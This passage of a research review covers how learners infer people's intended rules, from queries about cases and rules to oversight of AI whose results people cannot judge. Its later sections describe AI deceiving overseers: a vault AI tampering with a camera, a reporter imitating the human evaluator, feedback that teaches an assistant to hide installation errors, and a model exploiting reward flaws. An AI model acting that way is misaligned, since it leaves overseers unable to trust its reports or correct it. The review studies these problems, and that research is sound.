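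Or she may have had an *indeterminate intention with several acceptable completions*. She wanted less noise and less danger, and never considered which mattered more, because motorcycles cause both. She would accept a rule against noisy vehicles, against dangerous ones, against vehicles that are either, or against only those that are both. Her answer that scooters are banned is evidence that she would accept a rule that bans them, but not that she would reject one that allows them. A questioner who drops the noise rule because of her answer is therefore dropping a rule she would have accepted.

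The order of the questions doesn't matter if she can answer "either would do", as the teacher with two acceptable rules for "waterbird" did by saying "I don't know". But it can matter if she has to answer yes or no. Suppose she wants to give a single reason on the park's sign, and tends to ban whatever she is asked about first. If she is asked about the scooter first, she bans it as dangerous and then allows the pedal car. If she is asked about the pedal car first, she bans it as noisy and then allows the scooter. She would be content with either rule, and didn't have just one of them in mind.

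Finally, she may make a *decision when the question is asked*. She again had no settled view, but being asked makes her choose, and she would then object if someone reversed her choice. Suppose she has always allowed pushchairs, which move at 5 km/h, and banned mopeds, which reach 45 km/h. She has never thought about bicycles, which reach 20 km/h here, or electric scooters, which reach 30 km/h. She treats each new case like the settled case closest to it in speed.

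| Question order | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, then scooter | Bicycle allowed, because 20 is closer to 5 than to 45 | Scooter allowed, because 30 is closer to 20 than to 45 |
| Scooter, then bicycle | Scooter banned, because 30 is closer to 45 than to 5 | Bicycle banned, because 20 is closer to 30 than to 5 |

She follows the same method both times and makes no mistakes, yet the order of two questions determines whether the park is open to bicycles and scooters or closed to both. Each answer is good evidence of what she has just decided, which may be all a park attendant needs from now on. But it isn't evidence of what she meant when she wrote the rule, so someone fined last year for riding a scooter could reasonably object if her answer were used to prove that scooters had always been banned.

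A yes or no answer isn't enough for a questioner to tell these situations apart. Asking "Is that what you meant all along?" may not help, because the islanders who saw the aeroplane in the sky would sincerely say yes. Asking the councillor whether she would mind the opposite rule is more useful. If she wouldn't, both rules are probably acceptable to her. If she would, she may have meant this rule from the start or only just decided on it. The questioner needs evidence from before the question, such as the minutes, to find out which.

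## Is it easier to choose between rules than to judge cases?

A questioner could show the councillor a whole rule, such as "nothing with a motor", and ask whether that is what she wants, instead of asking about scooters and pedal cars. Sometimes this is clearly easier. If a learner can put the backdrop rule into words and ask whether "waterbird" means any bird in front of water, anyone will say no, and nobody has to construct a picture of a waterbird on dry land. But one answer about a rule covers every case, so to accept a rule correctly, a person has to know what it implies in all of them.

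### What a learner gains by proposing rules

A learner that proposes N candidate rules one by one, receiving a counterexample to each wrong one, may need N − 1 equivalence queries. Angluin describes a much faster strategy, in which the learner proposes the majority vote, a rule that answers "yes" to an input whenever more than half of the remaining rules do. If the majority vote is wrong about an input, at least half of the remaining rules are wrong about it too, so each counterexample eliminates at least half of them. The learner therefore needs at most about log₂ N queries, which is about ten for a thousand rules and a hundred for 10³⁰.

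However, the majority vote may not be a rule that anyone could accept. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, consider a learner that has to find out how someone ranks several things. Suppose three rankings are still possible: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority vote is circular and no ranking can match it.

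If the learner may propose only rules from its own set, it can need far more queries. Suppose a record has 20 yes-or-no entries, and each rule says "yes" to exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible records. When the learner proposes a wrong rule, the teacher can reply that the record it says "yes" to should get a "no". That eliminates only one rule, so the learner may need 1,048,575 queries. The teacher could instead name the record that should get a "yes", which would identify the correct rule. Braverman and colleagues point out that a teacher who picks one of these two counterexamples at random will reveal the correct rule after two wrong proposals on average.

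They prove that proposing rules is efficient whenever the choice of counterexample depends only on the pair of rules, the proposed one and the correct one, and would be the same if the two were swapped. The number of proposals is then on the order of the *Littlestone dimension*, which is the length of the longest series of yes-or-no questions in which every combination of answers fits some rule. It is never more than log₂ N. A person meets the condition on counterexamples if they go through familiar cases in a fixed order and name the first one that the proposed rule gets wrong. If they check only the cases that get a "yes" under that rule, they don't meet it and would be as unhelpful as the first teacher in the example.

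For some common kinds of rule, no method can learn efficiently from equivalence queries alone if the teacher picks the least useful counterexamples. Angluin proved this in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990) for rules like "fever and stiff neck, or chest pain", among others. For any reasonably short rule the learner proposes, there is an input, which Angluin calls an *approximate fingerprint*, on which very few of the other candidates agree with it. As a counterexample, this input eliminates the proposed rule and hardly any others. According to *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011), the best possible method for such rules needs a number of queries that grows roughly as 2^√n for n entries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. These results apply only if the learner must write its proposals in the same form as the intended rule.

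The problem disappears for many of these rules when the learner can also ask about single cases. For rules that never require an entry to be "no", Angluin's original method, which assumes correct answers, needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries for m combinations and n entries. With 21 combinations and 40 entries, that is at most 22 proposed rules and 840 cases. But most of the useful information comes from the counterexamples, because if the teacher rejects rules without giving any, some rules of this size take more than a million queries, even with questions about cases.

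### Testing a rule on random cases

Because Angluin doubted that an expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, she suggested a substitute. The learner draws random labelled examples and checks the proposed rule against them. If the rule gets one wrong, that example serves as the counterexample. If it gets them all right, the learner accepts it. For the i-th proposal, the number of examples is

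q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2),

rounded up, where ε is the error the learner may have and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (2022) gives a short derivation. A rule that is wrong on a share ε or more of inputs passes a test of q examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is no more than e^(−εq). With q_i examples, that is at most δ/2^i. The chances for all the proposals (δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on) then add up to no more than δ. Later proposals need longer tests because each one is another opportunity for a bad rule to pass by luck.

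For an error of 1% and 95% confidence, checking the first proposed rule takes 369 examples and checking the tenth takes 993. If a person has to label every example, checking ten proposals may mean judging about 6,800 cases.

The guarantee limits only the total share of mistakes. An accepted rule could be wrong about every case of some kind, as long as that kind makes up less than 1% of inputs. If that kind makes up one input in a million, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the 993 examples in the tenth test will include one. If bird and backdrop always match in the source of the examples, the backdrop rule will pass a test of any length, although a person who read the rule would reject it immediately.

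### Letting people look for the mistake

People can also search for a counterexample themselves. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a hate speech filter. A random batch of text probably contains no hate speech, but a simple web search finds plenty. An editor who monitors the filter may also notice a clear case that it missed.

A single example can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Suppose the intended answer is "yes" only within an interval that contains one input in a hundred. A learner that asks about random inputs needs about a hundred questions on average to find one inside the interval. Once a person supplies an example, two binary searches locate both ends to within a thousandth of the line's length in about 20 questions. In general, the number of labels needed for an error of ε falls from the order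 of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

A counterexample very close to the boundary of one wrong rule may reveal little about anything else. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore ask the person to look for a case that *all* the remaining rules get wrong. If there is one, the learner's rules are too simple, and it moves on to a more complex kind, for example from one interval to two. It then goes back to asking for labels, which usually take less effort than searches. For a rule made of three intervals and an error of one in a thousand, the learner needs at most about 13 searches.

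This method avoids some of the problems with constructed questions, because the person picks the case and can pick a clear one. Beygelzimer and colleagues rely on this when they assume that the labels of counterexamples are right. But they also assume that the person will find a counterexample whenever there is one, though in practice people find only the mistakes they think to look for. Because of this assumption, the learner treats an unsuccessful search as proof that no counterexample exists.

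### What happened when people could do either

The most direct comparison comes from *programming by example*, in which a person gives a few examples of the output they want and the computer writes a program to produce it. Usually many programs fit the examples. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) tested two ways of finding the right one. The first showed the current program in English, with up to five alternatives for each part. The second found places in the user's document where the candidate programs gave different results and asked the user which result was right, for instance whether an author's name was "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards".

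The 29 participants, most of them experienced programmers, each extracted data from a list of banks, a page of search results for chairs and a log from a biology laboratory. For one file they could browse programs, for another they got questions about cases, and for the third they could only highlight more examples in the basic interface. Mayer and colleagues had picked out 31 values in the three files that were easy to get wrong, and they checked those.

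| | Browsing programs | Questions about cases |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who used it | 13 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Average rating for usefulness, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Participants who rated it the more useful | 4 | 15 |
| Fewer errors than with the basic interface | p = 0.06 | p = 0.01 |
| More confidence in the result | no clear difference | p = 0.07 |

Participants clearly preferred questions about cases, but their errors did not differ significantly between answering these questions and browsing programs. Neither method took noticeably longer than the basic interface. Mayer and colleagues plot the errors without stating averages, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The benefit of browsing is doubtful, since fewer than half of the participants used the program viewer even though it opened automatically. Mayer and colleagues suggest that having it on the screen may simply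 have made people look at their results for longer.

Mayer and colleagues' questions were also easy by the standards of query synthesis, because they came from the user's own file, and the user could read the passage and see what the output should be. Jha and colleagues (2010) had instead constructed an input on which two candidate programs differed. In *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) again chose from the user's data, picking the input whose correct output was most uncertain given the remaining candidate programs. Mayer and colleagues' result therefore favours judging real cases over choosing between rules, and constructed cases might not have done as well.

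People who can read rules fluently may find them more useful. In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) studied 32 developers, who saw one candidate program at a time and could accept or reject it. To reject a program, one group had to supply a new input with its correct output, which made each program an equivalence query. Another could only mark parts of the program to keep or remove, and a third could do either. The table combines three tasks and counts an accepted program as wrong if it didn't do what the task required.

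| Feedback allowed | Median time per program, by task | Programs accepted | Wrong ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | 71 to 168 seconds | 32 | 4 |
| Marking parts | 50 to 61 seconds | 24 | 6 |
| Both | 54 to 96 seconds | 29 | 5 |

Marking parts was quicker than thinking of a counterexample, and when developers could do either, they marked parts about two thirds of the time. But they needed more rounds, so the total time did not differ significantly. Too few programs were wrong to rank the three methods, but across all three, 15 of the 85 programs that these trained readers accepted were wrong.

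Every developer also saw the values that each step of the program produced on the examples given so far. Nine volunteered that this helped, and one called it "lifesaving". The group that could only mark parts never added an example, so its members saw each program run on only one. Peleg and colleagues think this may be why that group accepted more wrong programs. If so, people judge a rule better when they see what it does in several cases.

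Feedback on parts of a program also lets people reject useless steps that examples can't rule out. Reversing a list twice leaves it unchanged, so no example can distinguish a program that does this from one that doesn't. Developers who could give only examples often ended up with programs that contained such steps. These steps matter if people have to read or maintain the rule, but not if they care only about its answers.

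### Why a rule may be harder to judge

The main difficulty is that people can't foresee everything a rule implies. Even the participant in Li and colleagues' study who wrote a rule for email addresses didn't notice that it excluded ".edu". Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Program Synthesis* that even users who can program don't gain enough confidence from inspecting a program. This is partly because programs are hard to read and partly because users aren't sure what they want in unusual cases they haven't seen.

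There may also be too many rules to choose from. Mayer and colleagues mention up to 10³⁰ programs that fit the same examples. A program with ten parts has that many variants if each part has a thousand possible versions. Their interface let people choose each part separately, which in this example would reduce the choice to ten much shorter lists. But this works well only if people can judge one part without knowing what the others do.

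People may also fail to recognise a correct rule. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a user wants the list of authors from each entry in a bibliography. The program that works for that bibliography takes everything between the first space and the first full stop after a capitalised word. Few people would recognise that as meaning "the authors", but they could much more easily check the names it extracts.

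Even when people understand a rule, their verdict on it may conflict with their verdicts on cases. In 2007 the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked people about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including people's decisions. When asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, most people said no. But when the question was about a man there who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, most said he was fully responsible.

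Different people answered the two questions, but the majorities gave conflicting answers, so some people would presumably have contradicted themselves if asked both. A learner that proposed "nobody is responsible for what earlier events made inevitable" would probably get a "yes" and stop, while one that asked about the murderer would probably rule that principle out. It isn't obvious which answer the learner should trust, because anger at the murderer may distort people's judgment, or the story may remind them of something they care about that the general question left out.

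Wording can be a problem for rules as much as for cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that most people will agree with abstract principles such as "be helpful" without having considered what they involve. It suggests testing whether people give the same support to equivalent versions, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". The test needs care, because those two may not be equivalent. An assistant that openly withholds an unwelcome fact deceives nobody, but some people would still say it wasn't being honest.

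Some evidence favours asking about principles. The order of the trolley cases affected philosophers' verdicts on the cases more consistently than it affected their acceptance of the doctrine of double effect.

### Rules that language models infer from people's choices

Language models have made it much easier to write candidate rules. A method called Inverse Constitutional AI starts with pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred in each pair. A language model suggests principles that could explain the choices, and the method then groups similar principles and filters them down to a short list, or *constitution*. People can then read the list and object to it.

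Some of the suggested principles are plainly wrong as general rules. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a principle that favours responses that engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. This may well explain one person's choice in one conversation, but any reader would see that it's too specific. The paper presents an improved version of the method, which asks the model for more general principles at the start. General principles are harder to reject on sight, though, because their mistakes don't show in the wording.

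Small changes in wording can also alter a rule. In *C3AI* (2025), researchers used a language model to turn 185 statements into instructions for choosing between two responses, and found that 88.5% needed no correction. In one that did, "Choose the response that seems like a friend", they changed "seems like a friend" to "makes the assistant seem like a friend".

A more basic problem is that a list of principles doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model used the principles to judge which response was better. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

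Suppose a person approves three principles, which favor the more accurate, the shorter and the friendlier response. One response is accurate but long and dry, and the other is short and friendly but wrong. A majority vote among the principles selects the wrong response by two to one, while a judge that gives accuracy more weight selects the accurate one. The person has approved the list but not either way of applying it. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with the system that applies it. When people are asked to approve a constitution, the hypothesis they need to judge is also the combination of the two.

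*Beyond Preferences* (2026) lists qualities that a constitution's principles should have, such as being clear, general and consistent with each other, and holding up when circumstances change or when someone tries to twist them. Reading a principle may be enough to check whether it is clear, but to check whether it holds up, someone has to think of the circumstances and the attempts to twist it. How well people choose between principles that a model has inferred still seems largely untested.

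### Showing a rule with the case that most damages it

A learner can combine both kinds of question by showing its leading rule together with a case that might make the person reject it. If h* is the leading rule, the learner can choose the case x with the highest value of

c(x) × (total probability of the rules that disagree with h* about x),

where c(x) is how bad it would be if h* were wrong about x.

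Suppose the councillor has banned motorcycles from the park, and the learner is considering three rules. The leading rule bans anything with a motor (probability 0.5). The other two ban anything that can go faster than 15 km/h (0.3) and anything louder than a conversation (0.2).

| Case | Motor rule | Speed rule | Noise rule | Probability of disagreement | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
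| Electric wheelchair | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Racing bicycle | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Pedal car with a siren | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The learner therefore tells her, "This rule would ban anything with a motor, including electric wheelchairs", and asks whether she wants to keep it, add an exception or look at a different rule. She may not have thought of wheelchairs when she read the rule alone. Suppose she keeps the ban on motors but adds an exception for wheelchairs. If the learner had asked only whether wheelchairs may enter, her "yes" would have eliminated the motor rule and left the other two. The learner would then have allowed a quiet golf buggy with a top speed of 12 km/h, which she wants to keep out.

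All three rules also ban ambulances, so comparing them would never lead the learner to ask about one. To find such a mistake, the learner can ask her to look for a case that the rule gets wrong, as Beygelzimer and colleagues propose. She may think of an ambulance within seconds, and the learner can then add emergency vehicles to the exceptions.

Showing her the rule first may influence her verdict on the case. If she has just agreed that motors are the problem, she might feel she has to ban wheelchairs to be consistent. The learner could sometimes ask about the case first and show the rule afterwards. If she then changes her mind, it should tell her that her two answers conflict and let her revise either one.

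The formula can also favour cases that she can't answer, since a strange case may have high stakes and divide the rules well. Multiplying the score by the estimated chance of a useful answer would make such cases less likely to come up. But if the rule's worst consequences are also the hardest to judge, the learner may then never show them to her, so it should keep a separate list of the serious cases it has left out.

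## What can be asked about outcomes that people cannot understand?

The councillor could object to a ban on motors because she understands what it would mean for someone in an electric wheelchair. But an AI system may propose plans whose results she couldn't judge even if someone showed them to her. Christiano and colleagues ask how people could learn the truth about such results from a system that has worked it out. They call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*.

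### A diamond that may only look safe

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

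To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to infer that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an added part that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They leave borderline cases aside. The question about the diamond has a definite answer, unlike the one about toy cars in the park, but the person can't see it.

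People can train the reporter on cases they can judge, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is obvious. But two different reporters would fit all the labels people give. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe.

A learner needs a disambiguation query to tell these two apart, but people can't supply the answer to one:

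1. If the predictor is right, the two reporters disagree only where a person would be wrong about the diamond.
2. If the trainers use only cases that people judge correctly, both reporters match every label, however many labels there are.
3. If a case that fools people gets into the training data, the person labels it with what they believe. That label counts against the direct translator and in favour of the human simulator.

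People's labels therefore either fail to separate the two reporters or favour the wrong one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a contest on this problem, describes two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, and so does any person who labels them from the video.

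Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this argument. In one of their examples, an engineer acts as the evaluator, labelling pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI system learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ when code contains mistakes too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, a system that performs optimally under all conditions will always imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, the system may still imitate the evaluator.

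This second result means that success can't be guaranteed, though it is still possible. The result applies to training methods that have no bias towards any of the systems that do equally well in training. Real methods may favour some of these systems, such as simpler ones, but it isn't obvious which reporter this would favour. Christiano and colleagues considered rewarding simplicity and speed directly, and for each they found a possible case in which training would still produce the human simulator.

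### Why harder cases only move the limit

The trainers could try to get correct labels for cases that would fool an ordinary observer. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of doing this.

A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observer, and then reveal what happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label then counts against a reporter that imitates this observer, but a reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 would still fit the label. That second reporter would fail if the AI exploited a weakness that nobody would think of, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

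AI assistants could help people discover such effects. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this help is honest and works well. A reporter could then answer as people would if the assistants had informed them as well as possible. The vault's AI may still have learned more than those people, because training a system to predict something can take much less computing than training one to explain it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

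Finally, a program could search for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and people could adopt it. But that picture may not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video without being able to tell whether the diamond was safe.

Each method adds correct labels and eliminates some bad reporters, but a reporter that imitates a better-informed person still fits the labels. The methods are progress if the AI's plans only do things such a person would notice. They are less reassuring when the AI searches for plans that look good, because a plan that fools everyone looks as good as one that works.

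People might learn more by comparing answers than from any single label. Suppose the actions and videos in two cases are almost identical, but a small slip makes the tampering obvious in one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, people may become suspicious even without knowing what happened in the other. However, Christiano and colleagues warn that a bad reporter could also learn to keep its answers consistent.

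### Three obstacles

People may be unable to judge an outcome because they see too little, because its consequences are too complex, or because it involves concepts they lack, and they need a different kind of help in each case.

Someone who sees too little needs more information. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could check the calculation until Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in 1846. Extra cameras in the vault would help in the same way, at least until the system found plans that fooled the new ones too.

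When consequences are too complex, more information may not help. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone sends its operator all its laser measurements, but the operator sees only clouds of points and can't work out the shapes of the objects around the drone. The operator needs help drawing conclusions from the data already on the screen.

The problem is deeper when a person lacks the concepts needed to understand an outcome. Someone in 1700 could not have said whether a plan would expose a bank's encryption keys, however long they studied it. They would first have to learn what an encryption key is and how it relates to things they already cared about, such as theft. Defining the right answer as what they would say after ideal reflection doesn't give the machine a label it can learn from now. Friedl and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that people and the AI describe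 the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues treat it as a central difficulty, but are unsure whether it makes up 5% or 50% of what remains to be solved.

ReQueST avoids all three obstacles by assuming that people can recognise danger when they see it.

### Learning from someone who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when people see too little and a learner ignores this. In their model, a person compares two records of what an AI did, such as two log files. If G(s) is the value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) is how likely the person thinks s is after seeing the record o, the value they give to the record is

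V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where the sum runs over all possible courses of events. The person then chooses between records according to the usual choice model.

One of their examples is an assistant that tries to install graphics software. If the installation fails, an error appears in the log unless the assistant hides it. If the log has no message about the installation, the assistant either hid a failure or never tried. Suppose a success is worth 6, not trying 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that a log with no message hides a failure will value it at −0.6. This is better than the −4 for a visible failure, so their feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. The feedback favors showing errors only if the person thinks the chance of a hidden failure is more than two thirds.

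People can also be too suspicious. If they doubt that an assistant has done its work whenever the log is short, they will teach it to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

Lang and colleagues prove that such training can go wrong in only these two ways when the record depends solely on what happened. If the feedback favours a worse way of acting over the best one, then compared with the best one, the worse one must make the person overestimate the results more (*deceptive inflation*), or underestimate them less while making the actual results worse (*overjustification*), or both.

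A learner could try to correct for this if it knew exactly what the person believes about the events they can't see. Even then, some ambiguity may remain. The person would make every comparison in the same way if their values were

G(s) + G′(s) + c,

where c is a constant and G′ averages to zero under their beliefs for every record they might see. (G′ must also be a sum of values for the separate situations that make up s.) In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Suppose the person thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. Values of 6 and 6 then give the log an average value of 6, but so do values of 0 with error messages on and 12 with them off. A learner that adopted the second pair would always switch off error messages. No comparison of logs can separate the two pairs, so the learner can't construct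 a disambiguation query from anything the person sees.

Lang and colleagues also tried the correction in four small simulations. The standard method found the best way of acting in none of them, while a learner given the simulated person's beliefs found it in three, one by luck. With real people, the learner would have to estimate those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimate do little harm, but only when no ambiguity remains.

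### Splitting a question into parts

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train AI systems for tasks that people can't easily evaluate. Developers can break a task into parts that people can evaluate, or train the system on easier tasks and trust that what it learns will carry over.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested the first approach with paid participants. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average and answered them. People answered the parts where the model's stated confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The test used 191 questions from eight collections, chosen because the model was least sure about them.

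Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of unaided people on questions about long texts, and 10 points higher on factual questions that required searching. It was 41.7 points lower on graduate-level science questions, although only about 15 of the questions were of this kind. We also learn little about people from the gain on long texts, because the model passed them only 0.5% of the parts.

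Accuracy did not improve when the task was to detect deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the model split the task into questions about gardening advice, and none of them was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every question correctly without considering whether the AI was being deceptive, so they have to trust whoever splits the task not to leave anything out.

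People may not be good at checking this. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025), crowdworkers combined partial answers correctly 97.3% of the time and took about nine seconds per question. They found it much harder to tell whether a question needed several steps or just one, and were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Listening to two sides

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the person would have missed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for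 one of two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words.

People chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate clearly helped, but people could get 50% by guessing. They started below that level partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic. A weighted vote among several people was more accurate, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after.

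What people learned from a debate may not help them much with other questions. When Carro and colleagues asked people afterwards about a different aspect of the same topic, accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily have been chance.

The single adviser was also a weak competitor, because the researchers assigned it the wrong statement in half of the cases. People normally ask an AI for the answer it considers best. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that several other ways of assisting human judges had no overall advantage over this kind of open consultation. It also reported no known published test in which debate or a similar method had beaten open consultation with a modern model and human judges, and Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't provide one.

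Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, which isn't always the case. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied panels, the opposite happened. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

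*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to produce training labels, describes an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate succeeded most often, but all four worked less well as the system being overseen became stronger. In the vault example, a debate would reveal the tampering only if one of the debaters had worked out that it happened and could explain it convincingly.

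### Explanations written by the model

A model can also explain its answer so that a person can check the reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. Each participant judged eight of a model's answers, four of which were wrong. Different groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

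| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Participants rated these explanations helpful most often, in 83% of cases, although this group accepted the most wrong answers. Explanations that argued both for and against an answer were the only kind in the table that helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

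*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions. Reliance increased at least as much when the predictions were wrong as when they were right, and overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

Explanations worked better for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a model's explanation agreed with 89.2% of its right answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. People who saw the answer alone agreed with 62.5% of the right answers and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Explanations may have helped more on the LSAT because its questions contain nearly everything a reader needs to check an argument, whereas a physics problem requires knowledge the reader may not have.

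A reader can check what an explanation contains more easily than what it leaves out. Presenting both sides helps only if the arguments against the answer include the important one, and in Palod and colleagues' study a model also wrote those arguments. An explanation of the vault's plan that never mentioned the camera could be entirely accurate and still leave people believing the diamond was safe.

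### Training on easy cases

Developers could instead train a model only on questions that people can answer and hope that it will also answer harder ones correctly. Researchers test this *easy-to-hard generalisation* with questions whose answers they already know. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in each of six standard test sets into ten levels of difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had done on them. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

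Training helped most on difficulty levels close to the one the model had trained on. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and some models did worse than before training. In a broad set of exam questions, for example, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring levels but got much worse from about the middle of the scale.

Some earlier studies had more encouraging results. Kordi and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Many of those studies used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues consider this a weakness, because they found that such measures mostly had little to do with what is difficult for models. But difficulty for people is the relevant measure when people can't supply the labels. If a question is hard for people but easy for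 a model, training on questions that people can answer may be enough. The newer results are therefore a reason for caution, but they don't show that the approach fails where developers would need it.

All these researchers could check the answers to the hard questions. Developers who can't check them would have to trust that the model had learned to give true answers and not just answers that people would accept. Friedl and colleagues' second result applies here, because the two kinds of model may behave identically in training.

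Some newer methods try to make true answers more likely. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is, so that users can later request the answer an ideal evaluator would reward. No ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so this too depends on the model generalising correctly. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers trained a model to comment on its own behaviour in an honest "persona". When they tested this on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit made-up flaws in its reward, the persona detected the exploitation with 96% accuracy. They could calculate that figure only because they already knew what the model was hiding, and the paper acknowledges that the persona probably relied partly on shortcuts.

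### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, people can rely on a result without understanding how anyone reached it. The statement and its proof are written in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks every step. It doesn't matter how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that was valid before any of the mathematicians involved understood it. ChatGPT had drafted part of the proof, and Aristotle, an automated prover, had translated the results into Lean. The mathematicians then noticed that a function in the draft, which was supposed to give a different output for every input, did not do so. This puzzled them, because Lean had already accepted the finished proof. They translated the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics and found that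 Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

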